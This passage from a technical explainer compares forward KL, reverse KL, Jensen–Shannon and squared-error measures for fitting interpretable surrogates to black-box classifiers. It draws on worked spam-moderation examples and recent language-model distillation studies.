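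Squared error on the probabilities is $0.1^2+0.1^2=0.02$ for A and $0.009^2+0.00099^2+0.00999^2=0.00018$ for B.

To compute the squared error between centred logits, we subtract the average of the three log-ratios $\ln(p_k/q_k)$ from each one and add up the squares. A's log-ratios are 0.118, −0.747 and 0, which become 0.328, −0.537 and 0.210 after centring, and their squares add up to 0.44. B's are −0.010, −0.011 and 6.908, which become −2.306, −2.307 and 4.612, and their squares add up to 31.9.

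| Measure | Surrogate A | Surrogate B | Closer to the black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.039 | 0.059 | A |
| Squared error on centred logits | 0.44 | 31.9 | A |
| Reverse KL | 0.048 | 0.010 | B |
| Squared error on probabilities | 0.020 | 0.00018 | B |

The measures disagree because of the "threatening" class, where B's probability is 1,000 times too low. On the logit scale, that factor counts in full. Forward KL multiplies its logarithm, 6.9, by the black box's probability of 0.01, which still gives 0.069, more than A's total of 0.039. Reverse KL multiplies the same logarithm by B's probability of 0.00001, so almost nothing remains. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) makes the general point that reverse KL puts less pressure on outcomes that the teacher supports and the student neglects. Squared error on the probabilities depends only on the absolute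 differences between them, which are small here.

If B gave "threatening" a probability of exactly zero and split the rest between the other two classes in the same ratio as the black box, forward KL and the logit error would be infinite. Reverse KL would be $-\ln0.99$, or about 0.010, and squared error would still be 0.00018. Those two measures penalize ignoring a rare class hardly more than badly underrating it.

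Forward KL is still fairly tolerant of errors on rare classes, because logarithms grow slowly. If we lower B's probability for "threatening" from 0.01, again sharing the rest in proportion, B's forward KL stays below A's until that probability reaches about 0.00008, or 1/130 of the black box's. On centred logits, B does worse than A once the probability falls to about 0.0045, a little under half the black box's.

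Whether B's error matters in practice depends on what people do with the probabilities. Imagine a moderator who reviews any comment whose probability of being threatening exceeds a threshold $t$. A low $t$ makes sense if missing a threat is much worse than reviewing a comment needlessly. Relying on B instead of the black box changes the moderator's action only if $t$ lies between 0.00001 and 0.01. On a scale where a needless review costs $t$ and a missed threat costs $1-t$, the wrong action has an expected extra cost of $|p-t|$. With two outcomes, squared error and forward KL both add up this cost over the thresholds at which the two models lead to different actions:

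$$(p-q)^2=2\int_q^p(p-t)\,dt,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\int_q^p\frac{p-t}{t(1-t)}\,dt$$

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the same weights for the corresponding scores, uniform for the Brier score and proportional to $1/(t(1-t))$ for the log score. Under the log score, a threshold of 0.001 has 250 times the weight of a threshold of 0.5. A moderator who would act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of a threat should therefore avoid B. One who hides comments when the chance of spam exceeds 15% should avoid A, because they would hide this comment based on A's estimate of 0.19 but not on the black box's 0.09.

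### When the gap is small

Write the surrogate's probabilities as $q_k=p_k+\delta_k$. The changes $\delta_k$ add up to zero, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. For small $x$, $\ln(1+x)$ is approximately $x-x^2/2$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=-\sum_k p_k\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{\delta_k}{p_k}\Big)\approx-\sum_k\delta_k+\frac12\sum_k\frac{\delta_k^2}{p_k}=\frac12\sum_k\frac{\delta_k^2}{p_k}$$

Reverse KL has the same leading term as forward KL but differs in the cubic term, which is $-\frac13\sum_k\delta_k^3/p_k^2$ for forward KL and half of that for reverse KL. If a surrogate gives the comment probabilities (0.89, 0.099, 0.011), forward KL is 0.000525, reverse KL is 0.000540 and the leading term alone is 0.000556.

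The approximation also explains how the measures treat rare classes. Let $r_k=\delta_k/p_k$ be the relative error on class $k$, so that $r_k=0.1$ means the surrogate's probability is 10% too high. For small gaps, the measures become:

| Measure | Small-gap form | Weight of a 10% error at $p_k=0.9$ compared with $p_k=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on probabilities | $\sum_k p_k^2r_k^2$ | 8,100 times |
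| KL, either direction | $\frac12\sum_k p_kr_k^2$ | 90 times |
| Squared error on centred logits | $\sum_k(r_k-\bar r)^2$ | the same |

KL divergence falls between squared error on probabilities, which gives rare classes almost no weight, and squared error on logits, which weights all classes equally.

Forward and reverse KL lead to nearly the same surrogate when the family allows a close match. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, prove that the gradients of the two agree to first order near a perfect match, and that the same holds for a wide class of divergences once they are put on a common scale. They also trained a small softmax model to copy a teacher's distributions on a varying number of inputs. The student ended with almost the same entropy under either direction when there were few enough inputs for it to match the teacher, but its entropy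 depended on the direction when there were too many inputs for its number of weights.

"Close" here means that every relative change is small. Zucchet and Linderman note that a small average KL doesn't guarantee this, because KL gives little weight to large relative errors on improbable outcomes. For surrogate B, which is such a case, the approximation gives 0.005, but reverse KL is 0.010 and forward KL is 0.059.

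KL and squared error on the probabilities nearly agree when the black box's probabilities stay well away from 0 and 1. With two classes, KL is approximately $\delta^2/(2p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the black box's probability for one class and $\delta$ is the surrogate's error on it. If the probabilities stay between 0.3 and 0.7, KL is 2.0 to 2.4 times $\delta^2$, so minimising either measure will usually give nearly the same surrogate. At a probability of 0.99, the multiple is 50. The choice of measure therefore hardly affects a local explanation of a borderline case, but it may greatly affect an explanation of a confident prediction. High temperatures also bring the measures closer together, because they pull all the probabilities towards equality.

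### One probability for two inputs

So far the surrogates have differed on a single input. A decision tree also has to give every input in a leaf the same output, which forces a compromise between inputs. Suppose a leaf covers two equally weighted comments, and the black box gives them spam probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50. The best value for the leaf, $q$, is the one at which the derivative of the total gap is zero:

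- Forward KL: $\sum_i (q-p_i)/(q(1-q))=0$
- Squared error on probabilities: $\sum_i 2(q-p_i)=0$
- Reverse KL: $\sum_i\big(\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\big)=0$
- Squared error on log-odds: $\sum_i 2\big(\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\big)=0$

Both forward KL and squared error on probabilities give the arithmetic mean, $(0.99+0.50)/2=0.745$. Reverse KL and squared error on log-odds average the log-odds instead. These are 4.595 and 0, with a mean of 2.298, which corresponds to a probability of 0.909. The result is also called the normalised geometric mean, because

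$$\frac{\sqrt{0.99\times0.50}}{\sqrt{0.99\times0.50}+\sqrt{0.01\times0.50}}=\frac{0.7036}{0.7036+0.0707}=0.909$$

The same two averages, with locality weights, produced the constants of 0.55 and 0.78 for the five spam comments.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each average is the correct way to combine two probabilities. The arithmetic mean is correct when one of several alternative cases applies and nobody knows which. The geometric mean is correct in other situations, such as when two reports repeat the same evidence about a single case. A leaf calls for the arithmetic mean, because a reader of the tree knows that a comment belongs to the leaf but not which kind it is. If 100 comments of each kind reached the leaf and their labels were drawn using the black box's probabilities, about 149 of the 200 labels would be "spam". The arithmetic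 mean, 0.745, predicts this count, whereas the geometric mean, 0.909, predicts 182. The geometric mean makes sense only if the analyst wants the leaf to summarise the black box's scores rather than how often it would call a comment spam.

The geometric mean is also sensitive to extreme outputs. If the black box's first probability rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the arithmetic mean moves from 0.745 to 0.750 and the geometric mean from 0.909 to 0.990. With the geometric mean, the leaf's prediction is then close to 1, even though the black box gives half the comments in it a probability of 0.5. If the black box gives one comment a probability of 0 and the other 1, as a forest can, the geometric mean is undefined because it becomes zero divided by zero.

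Label agreement would not show any of this, since 0.745 and 0.909 both mean "spam" at the usual threshold of 0.5. Tammet and colleagues similarly point out that binary accuracy can hide large differences between combination rules.

When the surrogate is a tree, forward KL can be finite on the data used to fit it but infinite on new data. A leaf gives a class zero probability only if the black box did so for every input used to fit that leaf, so forward KL is finite on those inputs. But if a new input reaches the leaf and the black box gives that class even a small probability, the tree's forward KL on the new data is infinite. Bounded distances stay finite in this case.

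### Entropy and Gini impurity

Forward KL and squared error agree on the value of a leaf, but they can disagree on which inputs should share one. Let $m$ be the average of the black box's distributions over the inputs in a leaf. The average gap between those inputs and the leaf is

$$\text{forward KL:}\quad H(m)-\overline{H(p_i)}\qquad\qquad\text{squared error:}\quad \Big(1-\sum_k m_k^2\Big)-\overline{\Big(1-\sum_k p_{ik}^2\Big)}$$

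where the bars denote averages over the inputs in the leaf. The averaged terms depend only on the black box, and their total over all the leaves is the same however the tree divides the inputs. The best split by forward KL is therefore the one with the lowest entropy in its leaves, weighted by leaf size. The best split by squared error has the lowest value of $1-\sum_k m_k^2$, a quantity known as Gini impurity.

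These are the two standard criteria for growing classification trees. *CART-ELC* (2025) calls Gini the most popular, and *Penalized Split Criteria for Interpretable Trees* (2013) notes that many software packages offer both but default to Gini. An analyst who accepts the default therefore fits the surrogate by squared error, perhaps without realising it.

As an example of the disagreement, suppose the black box gives a spam probability of 0.35 to comments with no links, 0.70 to comments with one link and 0.99 to comments with two. The three kinds are equally common, and the tree can split only once, on the number of links.

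| Split | Leaf values | Average entropy | Average Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than two links, or two | 0.525 and 0.99 | **0.480** | 0.339 |
| No links, or at least one | 0.35 and 0.845 | 0.503 | **0.326** |

Squared error joins 0.70 and 0.99, the pair of probabilities with the smaller difference. Forward KL keeps them apart because it gives a difference more weight near 0 or 1, and reverse KL and squared error on log-odds produce the same split. In the squared-error tree, any link makes a comment probably spam, whereas in the other tree, two links make it almost certainly spam.

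With more than two classes, Gini and entropy can also prefer different splits. *Kernel clustering* (2017) restates a theorem by Breiman that the best possible two-way split under Gini puts the most common class on one side and everything else on the other. Entropy favours balanced splits. When each class goes entirely to one side, the reduction in entropy equals the entropy of the division itself, which is largest when the sides are equal. For four classes with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, isolating the largest class leaves a Gini impurity of 0.367, compared with 0.400 for an even division that pairs the largest class with the smallest. The even division reduces entropy more, by 0.693 compared with 0.673.

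Gini and entropy often agree on which split is better, though. *Exploiting random projections and sparsity with random forests and gradient boosting methods* (2017) compares two candidate splits, one of which produces a leaf with a single class. That split has the higher gain under both criteria, 0.083 against 0.0625 with Gini and 0.216 against 0.131 with entropy.

*Understanding Random Forests* (2014) cites several studies in which the criterion significantly changed a tree's structure but usually had little effect on its accuracy. The choice therefore usually matters little to someone who only wants predictions. But a surrogate's structure is the explanation, so two trees with similar fidelity may still give a reader different accounts of the black box.

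### What happens during training

The comparisons above assume that the analyst finds the best surrogate under each measure. For linear models fitted by least squares, a formula does this. Surrogates that end in a softmax usually need gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The gradient with respect to the surrogate's logits $b_k$ determines how strongly each error pulls on the model:

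| Loss | Gradient with respect to $b_k$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | $q_k-p_k$ |
| Reverse KL | $q_k\big[\ln(q_k/p_k)-\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)\big]$ |
| Squared error on probabilities | $2q_k\big[(q_k-p_k)-\sum_j q_j(q_j-p_j)\big]$ |
| Squared error on centred logits | $2\big[(b_k-\bar b)-(a_k-\bar a)\big]$ |

For both reverse KL and squared error on probabilities, the gradient with respect to the surrogate's logit for class $k$ contains a factor of $q_k$, the probability the surrogate gives that class. If that probability is close to zero, training hardly moves the logit, however wrong the probability is.

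The effect is easiest to see with two classes. Suppose the black box gives a comment a spam probability of 0.99 and the surrogate gives it a lower one. The table shows how strongly each measure pulls the surrogate's log-odds upward. Squared error appears twice, computed once on the spam probability and once on the log-odds.

| Surrogate's spam probability | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Squared error, probability | Squared error, log-odds |
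|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 1.15 | 0.245 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.160 | 13.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.091 | 0.019 | 18.4 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.0014 | 0.0002 | 27.6 |

The measures have different scales, so only the trend within each column is meaningful. As the surrogate goes from undecided to confidently wrong, the gradient of forward KL doubles, while that of squared error on the probability falls by a factor of more than 1,000. With squared error, training therefore stalls on the worst mistakes. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) derives the same contrast, showing that under forward KL, a student that strongly favours the wrong word still gets a full-strength correction towards the teacher's choice.

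Squared error on log-odds pulls the surrogate toward the black box's outputs most strongly, and the pull has no upper limit. Extreme outputs can therefore dominate the fit, including ones that the black box got wrong. Kim and colleagues trained teachers on image data after randomly changing some of the labels. Once more than half the labels were wrong, logit matching no longer protected students from the noise, and KL at a temperature of 0.5 produced more accurate students. Copying errors is less of a drawback for a surrogate, which ought to reproduce the black box's mistakes.

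*SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much the stall slows training in a softmax classifier that starts with equal probabilities for all $K$ classes and learns from true labels. Under cross-entropy, the time to learn a class is proportional to $\ln K$ divided by the class's frequency. Under squared error on the softmax outputs, it is proportional to $K$ divided by that frequency. With 1,000 classes, the paper's formulas imply that reaching a probability of one half takes about 130 times as long under squared error. The analysis assumes noise-free inputs and ordinary gradient steps of a fixed scale, so an optimiser that adapts its step sizes could narrow the difference.

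The stall affects logistic surrogates, and neural ones with a softmax, when the analyst compares probabilities by squared error. It doesn't affect LIME's linear model, which outputs a number directly, so the gradient with respect to that output is proportional to the error. Nor does it affect a tree, which sets its leaf values by averaging rather than by gradient descent. Tsiolis and colleagues also find no such delay when they apply squared error to a linear model's raw outputs. Forward KL avoids the stall. It is also convex in the logits, so for logistic surrogates gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the best fit.

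Training with reverse KL stalls in much the same way as training with squared error. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the vanishing gradient of reverse KL and cautions that the result concerns the speed of learning, not where the optimum lies. When training is limited, that speed can still determine which errors remain.

Peng, Lv and colleagues (2026) measured those remaining errors in *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models*. They used reverse KL to train a language model with 1.7 billion parameters (the student) to imitate one with 4 billion (the teacher), on text the student had written. They tracked a fixed set of positions where the two models had disagreed strongly before training. Cases where the student's probability for a word was at least 0.2 below the teacher's became 29.6% less common, but cases where it was at least 0.8 below rose from 3.83%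 of positions to 4.48%. When they added forward KL at the 20% of positions where the models disagreed most, the share of these larger gaps fell to 2.79%. A vanishing gradient explains why reverse KL didn't close the largest gaps, but not why they became more common.

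## Does the direction of KL divergence matter?

Forward and reverse KL produce almost the same surrogate when a close match to the black-box model is possible. When it isn't, they differ in which errors training corrects quickly and in the final surrogate.

### Covering alternatives or dropping them

Suppose a black box predicts that a house will sell for about 200 or about 400 (in thousands), with equal probability, depending on a planning decision. Its predictive distribution has two humps, each with a standard deviation of 20. The surrogate is limited to a single bell curve.

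Forward KL averages $\ln(p/q)$ under the black box, so each hump gets half the weight. A curve that covers only the lower hump has a forward KL of 24.3, because its density near 400 is tiny. The best curve is centred at 300 with a standard deviation of 102 and has a forward KL of 0.94. It covers both humps, but it peaks at a price that has almost no probability under the black box.

Reverse KL averages $\ln(q/p)$ under the surrogate, so prices to which the surrogate gives almost no probability contribute almost nothing. Ignoring a hump therefore adds little to the divergence, but putting probability between the humps adds a lot, because $p$ is tiny there. The broad curve has a reverse KL of 3.7, compared with 0.69 for a curve that matches one hump and ignores the other. There are two such curves, one for each hump, and they are equally good.

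Researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of a distribution. Forward KL is infinite if the surrogate gives zero probability to a class that the black box gives a nonzero probability, and reverse KL is infinite in the opposite case. If a decision tree is fitted by reverse KL and the black box gives "threatening" zero probability for even one comment in a leaf, the leaf must give it zero probability for every comment, whatever the black box's output for the others.

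Reverse KL can also make a surrogate too confident about the leading class. Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, trace this to the way the measure splits into two parts. Pick one class $m$, and let $\hat p$ and $\hat q$ be the two models' distributions over the remaining classes, rescaled to add up to 1. Then

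$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)=\Big[q_m\ln\frac{q_m}{p_m}+(1-q_m)\ln\frac{1-q_m}{1-p_m}\Big]+(1-q_m)\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat q\|\hat p)$$

The last term measures the mismatch among the other classes, weighted by the total probability the surrogate gives them, $1-q_m$. Raising $q_m$ therefore shrinks the term even if the surrogate cannot fix the mismatch. In forward KL the weight is $1-p_m$, which does not depend on the surrogate.

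For example, suppose that for one comment the black box gives "legitimate", "spam" and "threatening" probabilities of 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04, and the surrogate has to give the last two classes equal probability. The surrogate that minimizes forward KL is (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), which keeps the black box's probability for "legitimate". The one that minimizes reverse KL is (0.71, 0.14, 0.14).

### Why a forward-KL surrogate looks less certain

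Zucchet and Linderman express the tendency to cover everything as an exact statement about entropy. It applies to any student with a final linear layer followed by a softmax.

Let $b_k$ be the student's logits on an input $z$. Apart from a term that depends only on the teacher, the average forward KL is

$$\mathbb E_z\Big[-\sum_k p_k b_k+\ln\sum_k e^{b_k}\Big]$$

Now multiply every logit by $1+\varepsilon$, which the student can do by scaling the weights of its last layer. At an optimum, a small change of this kind must leave the loss unchanged to first order, so the derivative at $\varepsilon=0$ is zero:

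$$\mathbb E_z\Big[\sum_k q_kb_k-\sum_k p_kb_k\Big]=0$$

Each logit equals $\ln q_k$ plus a quantity that is the same for every class. That quantity cancels, which leaves $\mathbb E_z\big[\sum_k q_k\ln q_k\big]=\mathbb E_z\big[\sum_k p_k\ln q_k\big]$. The left side is minus the student's average entropy and the right side is minus the average cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the teacher's entropy plus forward KL, so

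$$\mathbb E_z[H(q)]=\mathbb E_z[H(p)]+\mathbb E_z[\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)]$$

The student's average entropy therefore exceeds the teacher's by exactly the residual divergence. The proof works even if the two models are far apart, but the averages must run over the inputs used for fitting, with the same weights. It doesn't establish the equation for individual inputs. Zucchet and Linderman show that the equation holds for each input if the student can also rescale its logits separately on each one.

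Their paper is about neural networks, but the argument extends to surrogates used for explanation. The extensions that follow are not in their paper.

Multiplying the weights and intercept of a logistic regression surrogate by $1+\varepsilon$ multiplies its log-odds by the same factor, so the equation holds unchanged.

**Lasso penalties.** If the loss also includes $\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$, the penalty weight times the sum of the absolute weights, scaling the weights changes this term at the rate $\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$. At the optimum, that rate has to balance the change in the KL term. With an unpenalised intercept, the result is

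$$\mathbb E_z[H(q)]=\mathbb E_z[H(p)]+\mathbb E_z[\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The average forward KL in a leaf is the entropy of the leaf's value minus the black box's average entropy. This is true of every leaf, so it also holds for the whole tree when averaged over the leaves. It holds for a tree grown with Gini impurity too, because minimizing squared error gives the same leaf values as minimizing forward KL.

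The table shows the size of these effects for the spam classifier that gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.70 and 0.99 to comments with zero, one and two links. The surrogates are logistic regressions on the number of links, fitted by forward KL with the three kinds of comment equally common. The second surrogate has a lasso penalty with $\lambda=0.1$.

| | Black box | Logistic surrogate | Logistic surrogate with lasso |
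|---|---|---|---|
| Spam probability, no links | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Spam probability, one link | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Spam probability, two links | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Average entropy | 0.438 | 0.449 | 0.581 |
| Average forward KL | | 0.011 | 0.060 |
| Penalty term | | | 0.083 |

In the last column, 0.438, 0.060 and 0.083 add up to 0.581. More than half of the lost certainty comes from the penalty term rather than from the residual divergence. Choosing the features with a lasso and then refitting their weights without a penalty, as LIME does with squared error, would remove that term. A cap on the number of non-zero weights adds no such term, because scaling the weights doesn't change how many are non-zero.

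Someone who reads only the lasso surrogate would conclude that the black box's confidence on comments with two links is 84%, when it is 99%. A forward-KL surrogate's uncertainty reflects both the black box's uncertainty and the effects of simplification. An analyst can separate the two by reporting the difference between the models' average entropies on the fitting inputs. If that difference doesn't equal the residual divergence plus any penalty term, the fit probably hasn't converged.

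Zucchet and Linderman checked the equation on language models, which learn by minimising cross-entropy on text. The teacher is then whatever process produced the text, and its probabilities are unknown, but the equation still predicts that a trained model's average entropy equals its average cross-entropy. The two were nearly equal for four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and for eight smaller Pythia models, on the data each had last been trained on. After the OLMo models were trained further on instructions, the two averages no longer matched on the original data, as expected, because the result covers only the inputs used for fitting.

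### When reverse KL lowers entropy and when it raises it

Reverse KL has no matching equation. The same scaling argument only limits how widely the student's log-probabilities can vary, which doesn't determine whether the student's entropy is above or below the teacher's.

Reverse KL can either sharpen or blur the black box's predictions, even in a single tree leaf. If a leaf holds two comments with spam probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50, neither is below 0.5, and their average entropy is 0.375. Reverse KL sharpens this leaf by giving it a value of 0.909, which has an entropy of 0.306, while forward KL gives 0.745, which has an entropy of 0.568. If the probabilities are instead 0.9 and 0.1, they fall on opposite sides of 0.5. Both directions then give 0.5, which blurs the leaf by raising the entropy from an average of 0.325 to 0.693.

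Zucchet and Linderman found a similar pattern in their small softmax model. Each input was a random vector of 128 numbers, and the teacher assigned it an unrelated distribution over 64 outcomes. They varied the number of inputs from 192 to 67,584. In separate runs, they varied how widely the teacher spread its probability. Forward KL always raised the student's entropy above the teacher's. Reverse KL lowered it below the teacher's in most settings, but raised it above when there were too many inputs to fit or the teacher's distributions were too flat.

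They explain the reversal by writing reverse KL as

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)=-\sum_k q_k\ln p_k-H(q)$$

The first term pushes the student towards outcomes that the teacher favours. If the teacher's distribution is nearly flat, this term hardly depends on the student, and the second term, which rewards entropy, dominates. For nearly flat teachers, they prove that forward KL, reverse KL and a family of measures between them all reduce to the same least-squares problem on the logits. The expected rise in entropy is then approximately

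$$\Big(1-\frac hn\Big)\big(\ln K-\mathbb E_z[H(p)]\big)$$

where $h$ is the length of the input vectors, $n$ the number of inputs and $K$ the number of outcomes. The second factor is how far the teacher's entropy lies below the maximum. With $h=128$ and $n=2048$, the student loses 15/16 of it. This is a pessimistic case, because the teacher's outputs have no relation to the inputs and the student can only memorise them. A real black box has regularities that even a simple surrogate can capture.

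### Whose text, and how many outcomes

A language model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so distillation compares the teacher and student at each position in some text. In off-policy distillation, that text comes from the teacher or a fixed collection. In on-policy distillation, the student writes it during training. This choice is easy to confuse with the direction of KL, but the two choices are separate if the objective compares the models token by token. A derivation that starts from KL between whole texts fixes both together, because forward KL averages over texts the teacher would write and reverse KL averages over texts the student would write.

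Zucchet and Linderman tested all four combinations of KL direction and text source. They distilled Qwen3 teachers with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters into a student with 0.6 billion, using mathematics problems. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and both sources of text. On-policy text raised entropy slightly, but the direction had two to three times as large an effect. They ran each combination only once per teacher, though the results were consistent across the three teachers. Reverse KL never raised average entropy in these runs, so the reversal in their small model may be uncommon in practice.

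For a surrogate, the source of the text corresponds to the locality distribution. A tabular surrogate's predictions don't determine which inputs the analyst next uses to compare it with the black box, so the on-policy case doesn't arise.

Another choice in language-model distillation, how to handle the less probable tokens, does have a counterpart for interpretable surrogates. Comparing tens of thousands of tokens at every position takes a lot of computation, so many methods use only the $k$ most probable. Some rescale both distributions so that those $k$ probabilities add up to 1, while others put the remaining probability into one extra category.

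Rescaling the probabilities of the top classes to sum to one can hide a large error. Suppose a black box gives three classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and a surrogate gives them 0.45, 0.045 and 0.505. If only the black box's top two classes are kept and rescaled, the models look identical, because both give the first class ten times the probability of the second. If the remaining probability is kept as an "other" class, the forward KL is 0.647. An analyst who explains only the leading classes of a large classifier should therefore include an "other" class.

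In Zucchet and Linderman's small model, the effect of truncation on entropy also depended on whether the student or the teacher chose the $k$ outcomes. When the student chose them, the extra category raised the student's entropy more at smaller $k$, while rescaling left it roughly unchanged early in training. When the teacher chose them, the early pattern reversed.

### Measures between the two directions

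The generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each model with a mixture of both. With a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$m=\alpha p+(1-\alpha)q,\qquad \mathrm{JS}_\alpha=\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|m)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|m)$$

Setting $\alpha=0.5$ gives the ordinary, symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence. The mixture gives nonzero probability to every class that either model does, so the divergence stays finite even when one model gives a class zero probability. It never exceeds $\ln2$.

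At $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=1$ the formula gives zero for any pair of models. Dividing by $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ corrects this and puts the whole family on one scale. The rescaled value approaches forward KL as $\alpha$ approaches 0 and reverse KL as $\alpha$ approaches 1. For the comment with spam probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, it is 0.226 in the forward KL limit, 0.253 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.311 in the reverse KL limit.

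In Zucchet and Linderman's small model, higher values of the weight $\alpha$ gave gradually lower entropy early in training, but once training had converged, entropy dropped abruptly over a narrow range of $\alpha$. They saw a hint of the same abrupt drop when a language model learned from a copy of itself that had extra information about the task. Only pure forward KL left the model with more entropy than it started with, and weights of 0.25 and above all left it with less.

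Published weights can also be ambiguous. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *KDFP*, recommend a weight of 0.25 and describe the mixture as 75% teacher and 25% student. But their formula, which matches the one above, gives 25% teacher and 75% student at that weight. Their choice is nearer reverse KL if the description is correct, and nearer forward KL if the formula is.

### Which direction produced better students

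Experiments from 2026 produced different results about which measure works best. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DOPD*, found that the Jensen–Shannon divergence worked best for distilling a general-purpose language model. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, found that reverse KL worked best when they trained models to refuse harmful requests in four languages and tested them in ten. Their teacher was the same model, given an English version of the request and instructions to reason in English. Luong and colleagues compared the measures on off-policy instruction-following, and Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, compared the two directions of KL divergence on mathematics.

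| Study | Teacher and student (parameters) | Text | Score | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3, 8B to 1.7B | On-policy | LiveBench, higher is better | 41.5 | **42.5** | 41.9 |
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, itself | On-policy | Failures to refuse (%), lower is better | 12.8 | 10.9 | **10.0** |
| Qin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, itself | On-policy | Failures to refuse (%), lower is better | 2.7 | 2.4 | **2.0** |
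| Luong and colleagues | GPT-2, 1.5B to 0.1B | Off-policy | Overlap with reference answers, higher is better | 16.7 | 18.6 | **19.3** |
| Luong and colleagues | GPT-2, 1.5B to 0.3B | Off-policy | Overlap with reference answers, higher is better | 19.6 | **20.7** | 20.5 |
| Luong and colleagues | OPT, 6.7B to 1.3B | Off-policy | Overlap with reference answers, higher is better | 20.9 | **21.4** | 21.1 |
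| Jin and colleagues | Qwen3, 8B to 1.7B | On-policy | MATH500 accuracy (%), higher is better | 67.2 | | **67.8** |

Forward KL comes last in every row, but Jensen–Shannon and reverse KL are close. Yu and colleagues' student started at 35.4 on LiveBench, a general test of language models, and gained about 7 points in total, so the 0.6-point difference between the two is small. Jensen–Shannon's advantage over forward KL also depended on comparing the whole vocabulary. With only the most probable tokens, the two tied at 41.3, and with one sampled token per position, forward KL led by 0.1.

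Qin and colleagues' failure rate counts invalid answers as well as harmful ones. For the Qwen model trained with reverse KL, 61% of the answers in Swahili were invalid, which accounts for about 6 points of its 10.0% failure rate. Reverse KL's 0.8-point lead over Jensen–Shannon could therefore come from fewer invalid answers rather than more refusals. The ranking was the same for Llama and on a second set of harmful requests, which makes it more credible for this task. Refusal also suits a mode-seeking measure like reverse KL, since the student needs to learn one response firmly.

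Luong and colleagues found that reverse KL beat Jensen–Shannon only for the smallest student. They argue that a weak student does better by concentrating on the likely tokens than by matching a long tail of unlikely ones. In a toy experiment, the two directions of KL reached similar solutions with 1,000 outcomes, but reverse KL converged much faster with 50,000. Their argument about unlikely tokens hardly applies to a surrogate of a classifier with three classes.

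Some of reverse KL's advantage may come from how researchers generate the answers. A student with more entropy is more likely to pick a wrong token in a long solution. Zucchet and Linderman found that forward KL appeared to reduce accuracy when they sampled from the student's unmodified probabilities. When they sharpened those probabilities at test time, all twelve students scored between 43.0% and 46.3% on MATH500, above the untrained student's 42.9%. Luong and colleagues also sampled from unmodified probabilities, so their scores may partly reflect how sharp each student's probabilities were.

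That sharpness can remove uncertainty the student should have learned from the teacher. In Luong and colleagues' tests, students trained by reverse KL were more confident than the teacher, with an average confidence of 0.91, compared with 0.75 under forward KL. Jin and colleagues found that positions with an entropy of at least 1 made up 18.5% of the teacher's text but only 6.8% of the text from a student trained by reverse KL. Adding forward KL only where the teacher's entropy exceeded 0.8 brought the student closer to the teacher at uncertain positions and raised accuracy on MATH500 from 67.8% to 68.7%.

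The table ranks students by task performance. Agreement with the teacher matters more for explanation, and forward KL did better on that measure in Verbii and Lee's experiments.

### What carries over to readable surrogates

The students in these experiments are all neural networks, and the language models among them have at least a hundred million parameters. None is a sparse linear model or a small tree, so their scores are weak evidence about which measure produces the best explanation.

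The entropy equation also holds for logistic surrogates and trees fitted by forward KL. Its effect is likely to be larger for them, because a readable surrogate usually leaves a larger residual divergence. Reverse KL also tends to drop alternatives in these surrogates. This matters most when readers use the surrogate to find where the black box is uncertain, because reverse KL can make those cases look certain.

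Reverse KL also creates a problem for logistic surrogates, though large networks have made it less visible. Unlike forward KL, reverse KL is not convex in the surrogate's weights, so gradient descent can settle on a poor fit. Suppose a black box gives a spam probability of 0.95 to a comment with one link and 0.007 to a comment with ten. The surrogate is a logistic regression on the number of links, without an intercept. Forward KL has a single minimum, at a weight of −0.28. Reverse KL has one at −0.31 and another, much worse, at 3. Gradient descent from a large positive weight would stop at the second, and the surrogate would wrongly show that links make a comment look more like spam.

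## How does fitting by KL divergence work for explanations of Bayesian models?

Training a Bayesian model produces a posterior distribution, which gives the plausibility of every possible set of weights given the data. Software usually represents this distribution by a few hundred or a few thousand random draws. Each draw is a complete model with its own predictions, and the average of these predictions across draws is the posterior predictive distribution.

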